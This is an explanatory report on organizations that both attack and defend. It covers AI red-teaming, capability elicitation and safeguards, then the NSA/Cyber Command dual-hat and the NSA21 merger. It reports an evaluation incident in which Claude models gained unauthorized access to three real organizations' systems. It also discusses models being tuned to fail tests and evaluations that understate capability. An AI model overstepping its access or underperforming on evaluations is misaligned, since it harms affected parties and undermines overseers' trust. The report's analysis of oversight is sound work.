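# Combining offensive and defensive mandates in one AI safety organization

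## What it means to attack and defend under one roof

AI developers, and the government institutes that test their models, employ some people to attack AI systems and others to protect them. The attackers try to make a model misbehave, or to find out how much harm it could help a person do. The defenders build and run the measures that prevent that harm. Some organizations keep these groups apart, while in others they share a manager or a team, and sometimes one person does both jobs. A person, team, leader or organization has a combined mandate when it is responsible for both attack and defence. The advantage of this arrangement is that people who know how a system breaks are well placed to fix it, but the drawback is that few people look hard for faults in their own work.

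### Red-teaming, capability elicitation and safeguards

Red-teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before an adversary does. For example, a shop might test its guards by paying a stranger to try shoplifting. With a language model, much of the work is "jailbreaking", or writing prompts that get round the model's refusals. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a structured search for flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI", so the official definition already includes attackers and builders working together. People also use the word loosely for any kind of AI testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues against this usage and treats red-teaming as a single phase of a broader process.

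Capability elicitation is drawing out the most a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off, so that testers can measure how dangerous it is. Similarly, an engineer measuring a car's top speed disconnects the speed limiter and drives on a closed track. The techniques are mostly mundane. Testers write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, take many answers and keep the best, or run the model inside a scaffold, a program that leads it through repeated rounds of work. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

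There is some disagreement about what the result of a capability evaluation means. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound. The tester picks a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month, constructs a similar but safer task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities, prescribes demanding elicitation, with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds, and a variant of the model that almost never refuses. Yet OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because somebody may find a better technique later. Both descriptions seem right, since the tester aims for an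 upper bound but obtains a lower one, and the gap between them depends partly on how hard the tester tried.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from doing or enabling harm. They are like a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle, which keeps toddlers out without weakening the medicine. OpenAI's framework lists three main approaches against malicious users: training the model to refuse and to withstand jailbreaks, monitoring its use so that staff can catch abusers in time, and giving access only to people the company trusts. A separate set of safeguards covers a misaligned model, one that takes harmful actions without any user wanting them. These include human and automated oversight of the model's actions and tight limits on the systems it can reach. Safeguards are also used well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers sandboxes (sealed computing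 environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse by the public.

A developer needs elicitation, safeguards and red-teaming together. Elicitation shows how dangerous a model is, and so how strong its safeguards must be. Red-teaming tests whether those safeguards hold against someone trying to break them. A developer that skipped elicitation might put weak safeguards on a very dangerous model, and one that skipped red-teaming would have only its own designers' word that the safeguards work.

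Safety frameworks, the rules that developers publish about which capabilities they test for and how they respond to the results, connect these activities. They center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order, in which developers test capabilities before adding any protections, then assess the remaining risk once protections are in place, often using red-teaming as part of the evidence. OpenAI's framework covers the two stages in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, but the order of the stages does not determine whether the same people should write both.

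### Four degrees of combination

"Under one roof" can mean quite different things. The following division is a working one, not a standard in the field.

- The same person attacks and defends. Researchers do this when they publish a new defence together with their own tests of it.
- The same team does both. Its members may specialize, but they share a manager, a budget and a set of targets.
- Separate teams report to the same leader. The dual-hat, by which one officer is both director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and commander of US Cyber Command, is a large version of this, with whole organizations in place of teams.
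- The same organization contains both kinds of team under separate leaders, who may have no common superior below the chief executive.

Lower on the list, a finding has further to go before someone acts on it, and the tester has less reason to spare the defender's feelings. Real organizations do not always stay at one place on the list. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

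Decision rights, meaning the stated authority to stop a test, block a release or accept a risk, are separate from the question of whether attackers and defenders share a team. A company could keep the two groups apart and still leave the release decision to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch, or it could put both jobs in one team and give an outsider the veto. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting these rules.

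Outsiders have little influence over such decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established pre-release check on a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### Two expected gains and four expected harms

The six hypotheses below describe what a combined mandate might lead to. All seem plausible, and some already have a little supporting evidence. The cases are meant to test them.

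Defenders who work near attackers are expected to learn about attacks quickly, without a formal report or a dispute over who may read it. They are also expected to learn which routes an adversary would take, and to spend their time on those.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early example of both. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get dangerous biological information out of its model through an interface without the usual safety monitoring. The experts first worked out what a dangerous answer would look like, and concluded that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Anthropic found that changes in training reduced harmful outputs and that filters made it harder to collect the chained, expert-level pieces, and it put these measures into its public model.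 The account is Anthropic's own, and there was no company with separate teams for comparison, so it shows that knowledge can pass from attack to defence but not whether having both in one organization sped this up. In the same post, Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties to run national security evaluations.

The expected harms are more varied. The first is that one mandate can starve the other. Attack and defence compete for staff, computing power and leaders' attention, and a leader who cares more about one can neglect the other without ever deciding to. Defence can require a lot of computing power, so someone has to want it enough to provide that. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

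A second harm is that people go easy on their own work, which they can do without being dishonest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome of red teaming can change considerably with the team's makeup, its instructions, the tools available and the number of rounds of attack. A tired or hopeful tester can make each of these choices in the convenient direction, then take a failed attack as proof that the defence works.

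The third is that an organization withholds findings for offensive use. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep quiet and exploit it. Governments call this choice an equities decision. The worry is mainly about intelligence agencies, which have a standing use for unfixed flaws, but AI developers now find such flaws too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during tests that year, and that the company was disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

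Finally, attack work can itself do damage. Capability tests run without the safeguards that ship with a public model, because they aim to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. In those incidents, the environment had a live internet connection, and Claude models that were supposed to be attacking fictional targets gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic believes that its production safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. This harm does not require a combined mandate, since a company with separate teams can also fail to contain a test. The question for the cases is whether combining the mandates makes such harm more likely, or whether having defenders close at hand makes the attackers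 more careful.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer has a list of 100 dangerous tasks. Its safety framework sets a capability threshold of 50%. A model that can solve at least that share of the tasks must have strong safeguards before release, and any other model needs only ordinary ones. The new model solves 20% when lightly tested, with its refusals on and one attempt at each task. It solves 60% when fully elicited, with refusals removed and good tools. Testing starts on 1 February and takes four weeks, release is planned for 1 March, and strong safeguards take eight weeks to build and red-team.

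| Who runs the test | Reward | Result | Safeguards required | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Shipping on time | 20% | Ordinary | 1 March |
| Separate elicitation team | Finding the model's true maximum | 60% | Strong | 26 April |
| Combined team | An accurate score and safeguards that hold | 60% | Strong | 12 April |
| Combined team | Showing that its existing safeguards work | 20% | Ordinary | 1 March |

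The product team honestly reports a score of 20%. It tests the model roughly as a customer would and has no reason to spend another three weeks looking for a higher score that would delay the launch. The separate elicitation team does spend those three weeks, and gives its report to the defenders on 1 March, when they begin their eight weeks of work on safeguards. A combined team with the right incentives starts that work two weeks earlier, because the people running the tests see the score pass 50% in mid-February and begin on the safeguards immediately.

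The last row has the same structure as the row above it but the opposite outcome. The team's standing depends on the protections it has already built, so it leaves them on during the test. It then treats the resulting 20% as a measure of the model, though the figure largely reflects the refusals. OpenAI dropped a related shortcut in 2025. It had judged safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, an approach it describes as flawed in its revised framework, and it now assesses each safeguard separately.

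On 1 March, two of the four versions of this company release a model that can do 60% of the dangerous tasks for anyone who gets past its refusals. In both, the chief executive has seen a report that gives the figure as 20%. Good decision rights do not help much in these cases, because the person who can stop the release has no reason to do so. Rewards can also distort a test in the other direction. A red team whose budget grows with each alarming result may start counting half-finished tasks as solved, so that a model that can do only 45% of the tasks scores above the threshold.

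A company can limit this by fixing the method in advance, as OpenAI's framework does by requiring tests on a model that hardly ever refuses. But methods still vary. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers fund, notes that developers choose their methods partly according to their resources and the capabilities they expect to find. This is a sensible way to save resources, but it is slightly circular, because a developer that expects a model to be weak may test it lightly and so conclude that it is.

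Outside testers have different incentives from internal ones, but they may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem and proposed that evaluators do some active elicitation themselves, which makes such gaming harder. In November 2026 OpenAI moved partway toward outside testing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would examine OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

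The basic sequence in the example does occur. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own testing showed signs that its model Astra might have crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It later confirmed the finding, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September. It is much harder to know how often a test stops at the equivalent of 20%, because that result looks like good news and nobody has reason to publish an investigation.

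### The choice of cases

The eight cases involve organizations or researchers that both attack and defend, and whose public records show how they divided the work. They range from researchers who test their own defences to two large government organizations under one officer. Two cases come from American signals intelligence and military cyber operations. These are outside AI safety, but their offensive side is a permanent mission with its own customers, so the strain on a combined mandate should be easiest to see there.

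This way of choosing cases has biases. Developers write much of the record about themselves, and they publish attacks that led to good repairs more readily than attacks that led nowhere. Failures tend to enter the record when they are too large to keep quiet. None of the cases is a controlled experiment. Nobody assigned organizations at random to combined or separate structures, or tested the same model under both, and an organization that changed its structure could also have changed its leaders, its budget or the models it was testing. A case can show that one of the six effects happened and how, but not how often it occurs or whether the other structure would have done better.

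## One commander for the NSA and Cyber Command

The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, are separate organizations led by the same four-star general or admiral. This arrangement, called the dual-hat, was set up to help the new command get started. Cyber Command at first relied on the NSA for people, equipment and other resources (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and it reached full operational capability in 2010. Officials expected the shared post to be temporary, but two administrations have tried and failed to end it.

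### What each body does

The NSA has collected foreign intelligence since 1952. It also protects the government's communications and systems, and advises others on how to protect theirs. Congress sets military policy each year in a defence authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026 directs the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

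The Congressional Research Service lists four missions assigned to Cyber Command. Two are defensive: protecting critical infrastructure and democratic processes from hostile hackers, and securing the Defense Department's own networks. The other two are supplying cyber options for other military commands' campaigns and working with allies.

| | NSA | Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive work | Breaking into foreign networks to collect intelligence | Disrupting or damaging an adversary's networks |
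| Defensive work | Protecting government communications and systems | Protecting military networks, critical infrastructure and elections |
| Main legal basis | Title 50 (intelligence) | Title 10 (armed forces) |

The NSA and Cyber Command each already have both attackers and defenders. The dual-hat arrangement, which puts both under one commander, adds a link between spying and military action. Its hardest conflicts are often over which of these two offensive purposes the same break-in should serve.

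The law separates those uses fairly sharply. In *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Di Pane (2019) explains that the NSA's intelligence powers do not let it destroy or change an adversary's information, or harm someone else's network. For example, an NSA team can copy the files on a foreign general's computer, but the military would have to delete them. The NSA may still help by lending intelligence, technology and people. The separation is less strict in the other direction, since no law stops Cyber Command from collecting intelligence.

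### Why they share a head

The American military set up its first joint task force for network defence in 1998. Responsibility for cyber operations then moved to Space Command and later to Strategic Command, which held it for most of a decade. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command under Strategic Command because the Pentagon saw a serious and persistent threat from foreign hackers.

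Cyber Command's planners put it next to the NSA because spying and attacking start in the same way. An operator has to get into a server before reading it or wiping it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director quoted in an essay in The Cipher Brief, explained that the two activities use indistinguishable techniques but are legally distinct. The NSA knew how to attack but had no authority to do so, so the government built a second organization that could use the NSA's expertise under different legal powers, first as a smaller unit in 2005 and then as Cyber Command.

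Sharing a chief made it easy for Cyber Command to borrow from the NSA. The NSA's director already had trained teams, tools and secret access to adversaries' networks, and could lend them to the command without negotiating with anyone. Both organizations were based at Fort Meade, Maryland. According to Di Pane, many employees did intelligence work for the NSA and then "flipped their hat" to carry out a military operation.

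### The attempts to split the posts

The first prominent call for a split came after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agency's documents in 2013. That December, a five-member review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the NSA and Cyber Command have different leaders and that civilians be eligible to run the NSA. The group wanted the agency to concentrate on foreign intelligence and regarded command of a military unit as a separate job. Within days, before publishing the group's report, the White House refused to split the posts. Its officials said that having one person in both posts was the most effective way to accomplish both missions.

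By 2016 the administration had changed its mind. It told Congress that the dual-hat had been appropriate when Cyber Command was new, but that the command had since matured. Defense Secretary Ash Carter and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, both supported separation. Senator John McCain and others thought this premature and vowed to block it, and Congress wrote conditions for separation into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2017.

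Under section 1642 of that act, the defence secretary may not end the dual-hat alone. The secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, must jointly certify that a split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. They must also certify that it meets six conditions. Congress tightened three of these in the act for fiscal year 2020, whose changes C4ISRNET, a defence news site, described at the time. In paraphrase, the conditions are:

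1. Each organization has robust infrastructure that is sufficient for its own missions.
2. Robust systems and procedures exist for planning and executing military cyber operations, and for keeping them from interfering with other operations. The later act extended this to national intelligence operations.
3. The available tools and weapons are sufficient to achieve the required effects. The later act added that Cyber Command must be able to acquire or develop its own tools, weapons and access to networks.
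4. Capabilities exist for collecting intelligence and preparing target networks ahead of an operation.
5. Capabilities exist for training personnel, testing cyber weapons and rehearsing missions.
6. The Cyber Mission Force, which consists of the command's operational teams, has reached full operational capability. The later act added that the force must have demonstrated that it can carry out the department's cyber missions.

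The change to the sixth condition is easy to understand, because a fully staffed team could still be unable to do very much. In May 2018 the command declared that all 133 teams had reached full operational capability, but this largely meant that it had filled them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2019 that the military had built the force too quickly and that its readiness had suffered. The commander of Army Cyber Command told the Senate that an average operator in the Army's part of the force could spend half of a six-year enlistment in training.

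Obama signed the original conditions into law but objected to them. In a statement reported by ExecutiveGov, he called them "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens" on a decision that he thought belonged to the executive branch. In August 2017, President Trump ordered Cyber Command's elevation to a full combatant command, on a level with Pacific Command or Special Operations Command. In the same memorandum, reprinted in the U.S. Code, he asked the defence secretary to recommend what the command's future relationship with the NSA should be. The elevation took effect in May 2018, but the dual-hat arrangement remained in place.

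Trump's officials tried again in December 2020, a few weeks before he left office. Members of Congress objected immediately, and military leaders rejected the plan. Because certification had to be joint, the acting defence secretary could not go ahead without General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who never certified that the conditions had been met.

A review under President Biden then favored keeping one commander. General Paul Nakasone, who held both posts at the time, said it had found "substantial benefits" and compelling evidence for doing so. Nakasone was not neutral, but the finding did not depend on him alone. General Dan Caine, whom Trump chose as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2025, told senators that he agreed with a 2022 study that had recommended strengthening the role.

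### From Haugh's dismissal to the position in late 2026

In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had led the NSA and Cyber Command for a little over a year. The administration gave no reason, and the activist Laura Loomer claimed credit. Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* reported that experts expected the vacancy to make separation easier. During the transition, Trump's advisers had already worked on a proposal to separate the two, and Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, had also called for a split. The Heritage Foundation organized Project 2025, although Di Pane's report for Heritage had recommended keeping the dual-hat.

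Members of Congress from both parties quickly objected. At a House hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of the cyber subcommittee, warned the Pentagon that none of the members who oversee it supported splitting Cyber Command from the NSA. The senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, agreed, according to DefenseScoop's *Members of Congress vow not to split Cyber Command, NSA*. Democratic senators had already written to Trump with a similar warning.

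About five months after Haugh's dismissal, the administration quietly gave up the idea. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* attributed the decision to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials. They reportedly believed that dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years and that fully reassembling the organizations would take another three. This estimate comes from anonymous sources and no published plan supports it, so the figures are probably best read as a sign of how entangled the two bodies had become. There was apparently no presidential memorandum either, and a White House official said nobody had made a long-term decision.

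Congress added another obstacle in the act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1508 bars the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the commander's "responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight". The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* described this as effectively preserving the dual-hat. The quoted wording doesn't mention the NSA, so a lawyer might still argue over what it forbids.

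On the day he signed the act, Trump nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, an officer with a special operations background, for both posts. Rudd told senators in January 2026 that the dual-hat had been effective but that he would keep assessing it, a weaker endorsement than his acting predecessor had given, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump's cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he'll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026). The Senate confirmed him in March. He took over both organizations on 20 March, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026).

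The dual-hat was still in place in the autumn, as Congress debated how to organize the military's cyber forces. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted down a proposal to create a Cyber Force under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*). Such a force would be a new branch of the military that supplies cyber personnel, so it could exist with or without a shared commander for the NSA and Cyber Command. The committee's draft of the 2027 act included an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources for its growing responsibilities. Congress had not finished the act by mid-September, when *SDA hopes to keep certain decision-making authorities as Congress weighs its future* (Vincent, 2026) still described drafts.

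### Listening to a network or disrupting it

A shared commander's most obvious choice is whether to keep listening to an adversary or to act, which military planners call weighing intelligence gain against loss. Suppose the NSA has hidden access to a server where a hostile group plans its work. Cyber Command could use the same access to shut the server down. The group would lose its files for a while, but it would also learn that somebody had been inside. It would change its passwords, look for the intruder's software and perhaps move to systems the NSA could not reach. If the NSA had used the same software elsewhere, other targets could find it too.

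The two organizations conflict partly because they approach operations differently. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Axios that intelligence operations "tend to be quiet", whereas the spirit of a military operation is to engage the enemy. Someone has to decide when disrupting a target is worth more than the intelligence the NSA would collect by waiting.

In November 2016, for example, Cyber Command began Operation Glowing Symphony, an attack on Islamic State's propaganda network. Its operators had obtained passwords for administrators' accounts, which they used to lock out the group's media staff and delete material such as battlefield videos. The Washington Post reported the following year that the group had restored some of the content or moved it to other servers, so at least part of the military gain was short-lived. Anyone who had been secretly reading those accounts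 would also have lost access once the owners realized what had happened.

Ash Carter, who was defence secretary during the campaign, later said this kind of caution had gone too far. He wrote in 2017 that when Cyber Command did produce something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because it would interfere with collection. He thought this would have been reasonable if the collection had been producing a steady stream of usable intelligence, but in his view it had not. Admiral Michael Rogers, who held both posts, was more positive about the campaign and credited it with giving the command key experience.

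The disagreement persisted even though the dual-hat was in force throughout, partly because Rogers could settle disputes only between his own two organizations. He had no power over the CIA, the FBI or the State Department, which had their own interests. Before the operation, officials argued over whether to warn the allied countries that hosted the group's servers.

Both options exploit the flaw and neither discloses it, so this choice differs from an equities decision. AI developers face a choice more like this one when they discover somebody misusing a model. An immediate ban stops the harm, but watching the account for another week might reveal the person's methods and accomplices. The defenders who handle the abuse may want the ban, while colleagues who study attackers may want to keep watching.

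### Arguments about the shared leader

Speed is the most common argument for the dual-hat. Lieutenant General William Hartman, who led both bodies in an acting capacity after Haugh, told senators that it let him move with the necessary "speed and agility and unity of effort" (Breaking Defense, *Acting CYBERCOM chief says dual-hat NSA role key to 'speed' in cyberspace*). He said it also forces leaders across both organizations to work together. Caine made a similar case and added that some important allies also keep their signals intelligence and cyber operations under one leader. He thought that matching them made the relationships easier.

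These claims are plausible but hard for an outsider to check. Most of the operations are secret, and the officers who praise the arrangement have often held the job. Cyber Command has never had a separate head at its present size, so there is no record of how much slower it would be under one. A critic can also accept that a single commander makes operations faster and still dislike the speed. The essay in The Cipher Brief argues that some caution and friction is justified, since the internet is so valuable to the United States that nobody should be able to disrupt it too easily.

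The second claimed benefit is that a commander who bears the consequences for both missions has more reason to balance them. If intelligence collectors and military operators want to use the same access point, the shared commander can decide between them quickly. Di Pane argues that with two leaders, the dispute might have to go to the defence secretary and the National Security Council, and that each leader would be more protective of their own mission.

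A single commander may refuse too many operations if they care more about signals intelligence, or approve too many if they care more about disruption. Critics have complained of bias in both directions. Some people in the intelligence world believe that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, according to The Record, while others say that fear of exposing the NSA's spying stops the command from attacking as often as it should. Both could be true, because the first complaint is about staff and equipment and the second is about permission to act. Under one commander, the side that loses a dispute has to bypass its own boss to appeal. Two leaders would take longer to settle disputes, but each side would have someone whose job was to argue its case to the secretary of defense.

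The essay in The Cipher Brief treats the loss of independent advice as a more serious problem than the workload. Its analogy is an admiral who commands American forces in the Pacific and is also the main source of intelligence on China, runs the spying there and decides which information about China is secret. The president would have trouble getting a second opinion. Similarly, the chief executive of an AI company might hear about a dangerous capability, and whether the safeguards are adequate, from one person who runs both teams. If that person is wrong about how the two compare, there may be nobody of equal rank to say so.

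Another objection is that the job is too big for one person. The Obama administration wanted each organization to have a leader who could give it full attention, and even Caine, who supports the dual-hat, acknowledged that it places a burden on one person. Defenders can point out that the NSA's deputy director handles much of the agency's daily work. But the more the deputy decides, the less the organizations benefit from sharing a leader.

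Rudd's first year gives some idea of the workload. Intelligence Online reported in July 2026 that the NSA had lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump's return to office. In August, Hegseth announced what *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026) describes as the largest transformation of Cyber Command in more than 16 years, including a new system for managing its personnel. In September, Rudd told the NSA's workforce about a rapid internal reorganization. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the reorganization's effect on relations with Cyber Command was still unclear. One officer is therefore responsible for two overhauls at once, though a supporter of the dual-hat might reply that this is the best time to have someone who can coordinate them.

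A shared post also creates a single point of failure. After Trump removed Haugh, both organizations had an acting head until Rudd took over almost a year later. If the posts were separate, dismissing one officer would leave the other in place. But the country would have to find two people. Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of the Senate's cyber subcommittee, complained after Haugh's removal that the United States does not have enough leaders of this kind.

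Finally, some critics object to a military officer leading the world's largest spy agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, the commander of Cyber Command must hold the rank of general or admiral, so a civilian cannot run the NSA while the dual-hat remains. Separating the posts would allow a civilian director but not guarantee one. Supporters of the dual-hat can answer that a civilian deputy gives the agency some civilian leadership, but the deputy still reports to a military officer.

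### Arguments about shared staff and tools

Several other arguments about the dual-hat actually concern how much the two organizations share below the top. One is the risk of exposing the NSA's tools. Each time Cyber Command uses a tool against a target, the target has another chance to find it and learn how it works. A tool that could have gone unnoticed for years in a spying operation may last only days once it has caused visible damage. Di Pane, who sets out this objection, notes that it stems mainly from Cyber Command's reliance on the NSA for support. The risk would be the same under two separate commanders if their organizations kept sharing the same tools.

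The remedy is to give Cyber Command its own tools, so that the discovery of one does less damage to the NSA. That costs money and means building some things twice. It may also leave the command with worse tools for a time, which is why Congress made having sufficient tools one of the conditions for a split.

Staffing arguments favour keeping the NSA and Cyber Command together. They hire the same kinds of people, and some employees move between them as needed. If a split forced these employees to choose, each organization would have to replace the ones it lost from a small pool, in competition with private employers who pay more. New recruits would need years to become as skilled. This is a strong reason not to divide the workforce suddenly, but a weaker reason to keep one commander, since two leaders could agree to keep sharing staff.

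Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told Axios that separating the organizations could be "disastrous" because they share so much intelligence. He predicted that the government would reverse the decision, but probably only after an intelligence failure. Much of the danger would go away if officials gave each organization its own leader but kept the joint teams and databases, though it would return if those leaders then began to guard their own resources, as Di Pane expects.

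Working habits are harder to assign to either organization. Intelligence agencies are careful because a careless operation can lose them a source that took years to develop. Cyber Command developed inside the NSA and adopted similar procedures for approving operations. Critics worry that these procedures make it too cautious for military work, where speed and aggression are often an advantage. A separate commander could write new procedures, but staff who trained at the NSA would keep many of the old habits.

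The government could therefore separate the leaders first and the rest later. The essay in The Cipher Brief proposed this shortly before Cyber Command's elevation, and Obama's 2016 statement also envisaged separate leaders who would keep drawing on shared capabilities. An obvious objection is that the leaders would fight over the shared resources, so it might be simpler to wait until the command could stand alone and then separate everything at once. The essay answered that a split had seemed imminent for years and might never come, and so far it has not.

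Congress chose the opposite order, in which Cyber Command must become largely self-sufficient before it can have its own leader. Nearly all of the six conditions Congress set concern infrastructure, tools and trained people. This protects the command from losing the NSA's support too early, but it may also weaken its incentive to become self-sufficient, because it can keep borrowing what it needs.

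The command has nevertheless become more independent. In 2019 Congress still let it spend only $75 million a year on new contracts under its own purchasing authority. A 2021 law gave its commander direct control over the budget for training and equipping the Cyber Mission Force from fiscal year 2024. The next year's act ordered a review of how far the capabilities of Cyber Command and the NSA should be joint or merely compatible. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would create a pilot programme to pay private companies to gain and maintain access to networks under the command's authority. If that worked, Cyber Command would have a source of access that did not depend on the NSA, whether or not the two still shared a commander.

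## The NSA's merger of its own attackers and defenders

Under the dual-hat arrangement, one person leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA also has its own combined mandate for attack and defense, which is older than Cyber Command. That makes the agency itself a closer parallel to an AI developer than the dual-hat is, because the people who attack a developer's model and the people who protect it work on the same product. In 2013 a presidential panel advised moving the NSA's defenders out of the agency. The NSA merged them with its attackers instead, and it has since reversed parts of the merger.

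### Two directorates and the same software

Until 2016, the NSA's attackers worked in the Signals Intelligence Directorate and its defenders in the Information Assurance Directorate. In the trade magazine FCW, Lyngaas (2016) wrote that the defenders' work included discovering software flaws and the attackers' work included exploiting them. The attackers also searched for flaws, often in the same programs as the defenders.

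This caused less trouble during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and the United States used largely separate equipment. The NSA could exploit a weakness in a Soviet cipher machine without putting Americans at risk. Today a foreign ministry and an American hospital may run the same version of Windows, so a flaw the NSA keeps secret to spy on the ministry could also leave the hospital open to attack.

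The spread of commercial software also made it harder to fix a flaw quietly. The armed forces could once repair their own systems by secret order and leave the enemy's vulnerable. Microsoft can protect its customers only by sending all of them a patch, which reveals the flaw to foreign governments. The President's Review Group, the panel that urged Obama to end the dual-hat, concluded that the NSA's two missions conflicted more fundamentally than before.

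The defenders were the smaller side, though estimates of the gap vary widely. *NSA Plans Controversial Restructure* (Hackett, 2016) reported that there were 3,000 defenders and that the attackers outnumbered them eight to one. The historian Matthew Aid thought the attackers' directorate was only about twice as large as the defenders', according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* (2016).

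The defenders also depended more on outsiders. They spent almost two years helping Microsoft limit "pass the hash", a technique in which an intruder logs in with the stolen, scrambled form of a password. Curtis Dukes, their last director, said they had helped respond to every major cyber incident of the previous two years, including the theft of federal personnel records. This work required companies to show NSA staff their weak points and trust them not to tell the agency's spies.

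People who knew the agency disagreed about how separate the directorates were. Aid, relying on friends inside, compared them to two tribes, one military and the other descended from a circle of unmilitary West Coast cryptographers. Dickie George, a former head of the defensive side, told CyberScoop that the technical staff had always talked and shared techniques. Both accounts can be true, since specialists can cooperate every day while their directorates compete for money. Michael Hayden had kept the two apart when he reorganized the agency in 2000 because he wanted an organization that was committed to defence and that outsiders could see was committed.

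### The advice to separate them

In December 2013 the President's Review Group recommended making the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate a separate agency within the Defense Department. The new agency would report to the department's cyber policy officials instead of through intelligence channels. The group would have preferred to put it at the core of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber work, but expected Congress to resist moving the budget.

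Its main reason was the conflict of interest over flaws that the attackers want to keep open. The group also thought that senior managers would notice offensive work more than defensive work. A successful break-in produces new intelligence that they can read, whereas when defence succeeds, mostly nothing happens. Defence can lose out in this way even if everyone acts in good faith. An AI company could have the same problem if its red team showed executives alarming demonstrations while its safeguards team showed them a steady graph.

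The group was also concerned about trust. The experts it consulted doubted that the NSA was committed to defence, and much of the country's critical infrastructure belongs to private companies that could refuse to cooperate. The group hoped that a new agency would regain the trust of some of them.

The group accepted the best argument for staying together, which is that people learn by both breaking into systems and defending them. It argued that the two sides could and must keep cooperating as separate agencies. That may be right, but the group did not show how this would work once they had different bosses and different secrets.

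### NSA21

Admiral Rogers, then the director, did the opposite. At an event in January 2016, he complained that the agency had created "two cylinders of excellence" and then built granite walls between them, Hackett reported. He presented his plan, NSA21 (short for NSA in the 21st century), to the workforce on 4 February, according to a notice from the NSA (2016).

The plan organized the agency into six directorates. One, Operations, took over both signals intelligence and information assurance. The others covered capabilities, research, outside relations, staff and purchasing. Federal News Network reported that integration would take two years. The agency's official reasons could justify almost any reorganization. They included new threats, changes in global communications and rising demand for its products.

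Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman from California who supported the merger, argued that in cyber matters the line between collecting intelligence and protecting one's own information had practically disappeared, according to Fortune (2016). Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA who also supported it, told CyberScoop that there was now one global network rather than separate friendly and adversary ones, so what the agency learned from one mission should strengthen the other.

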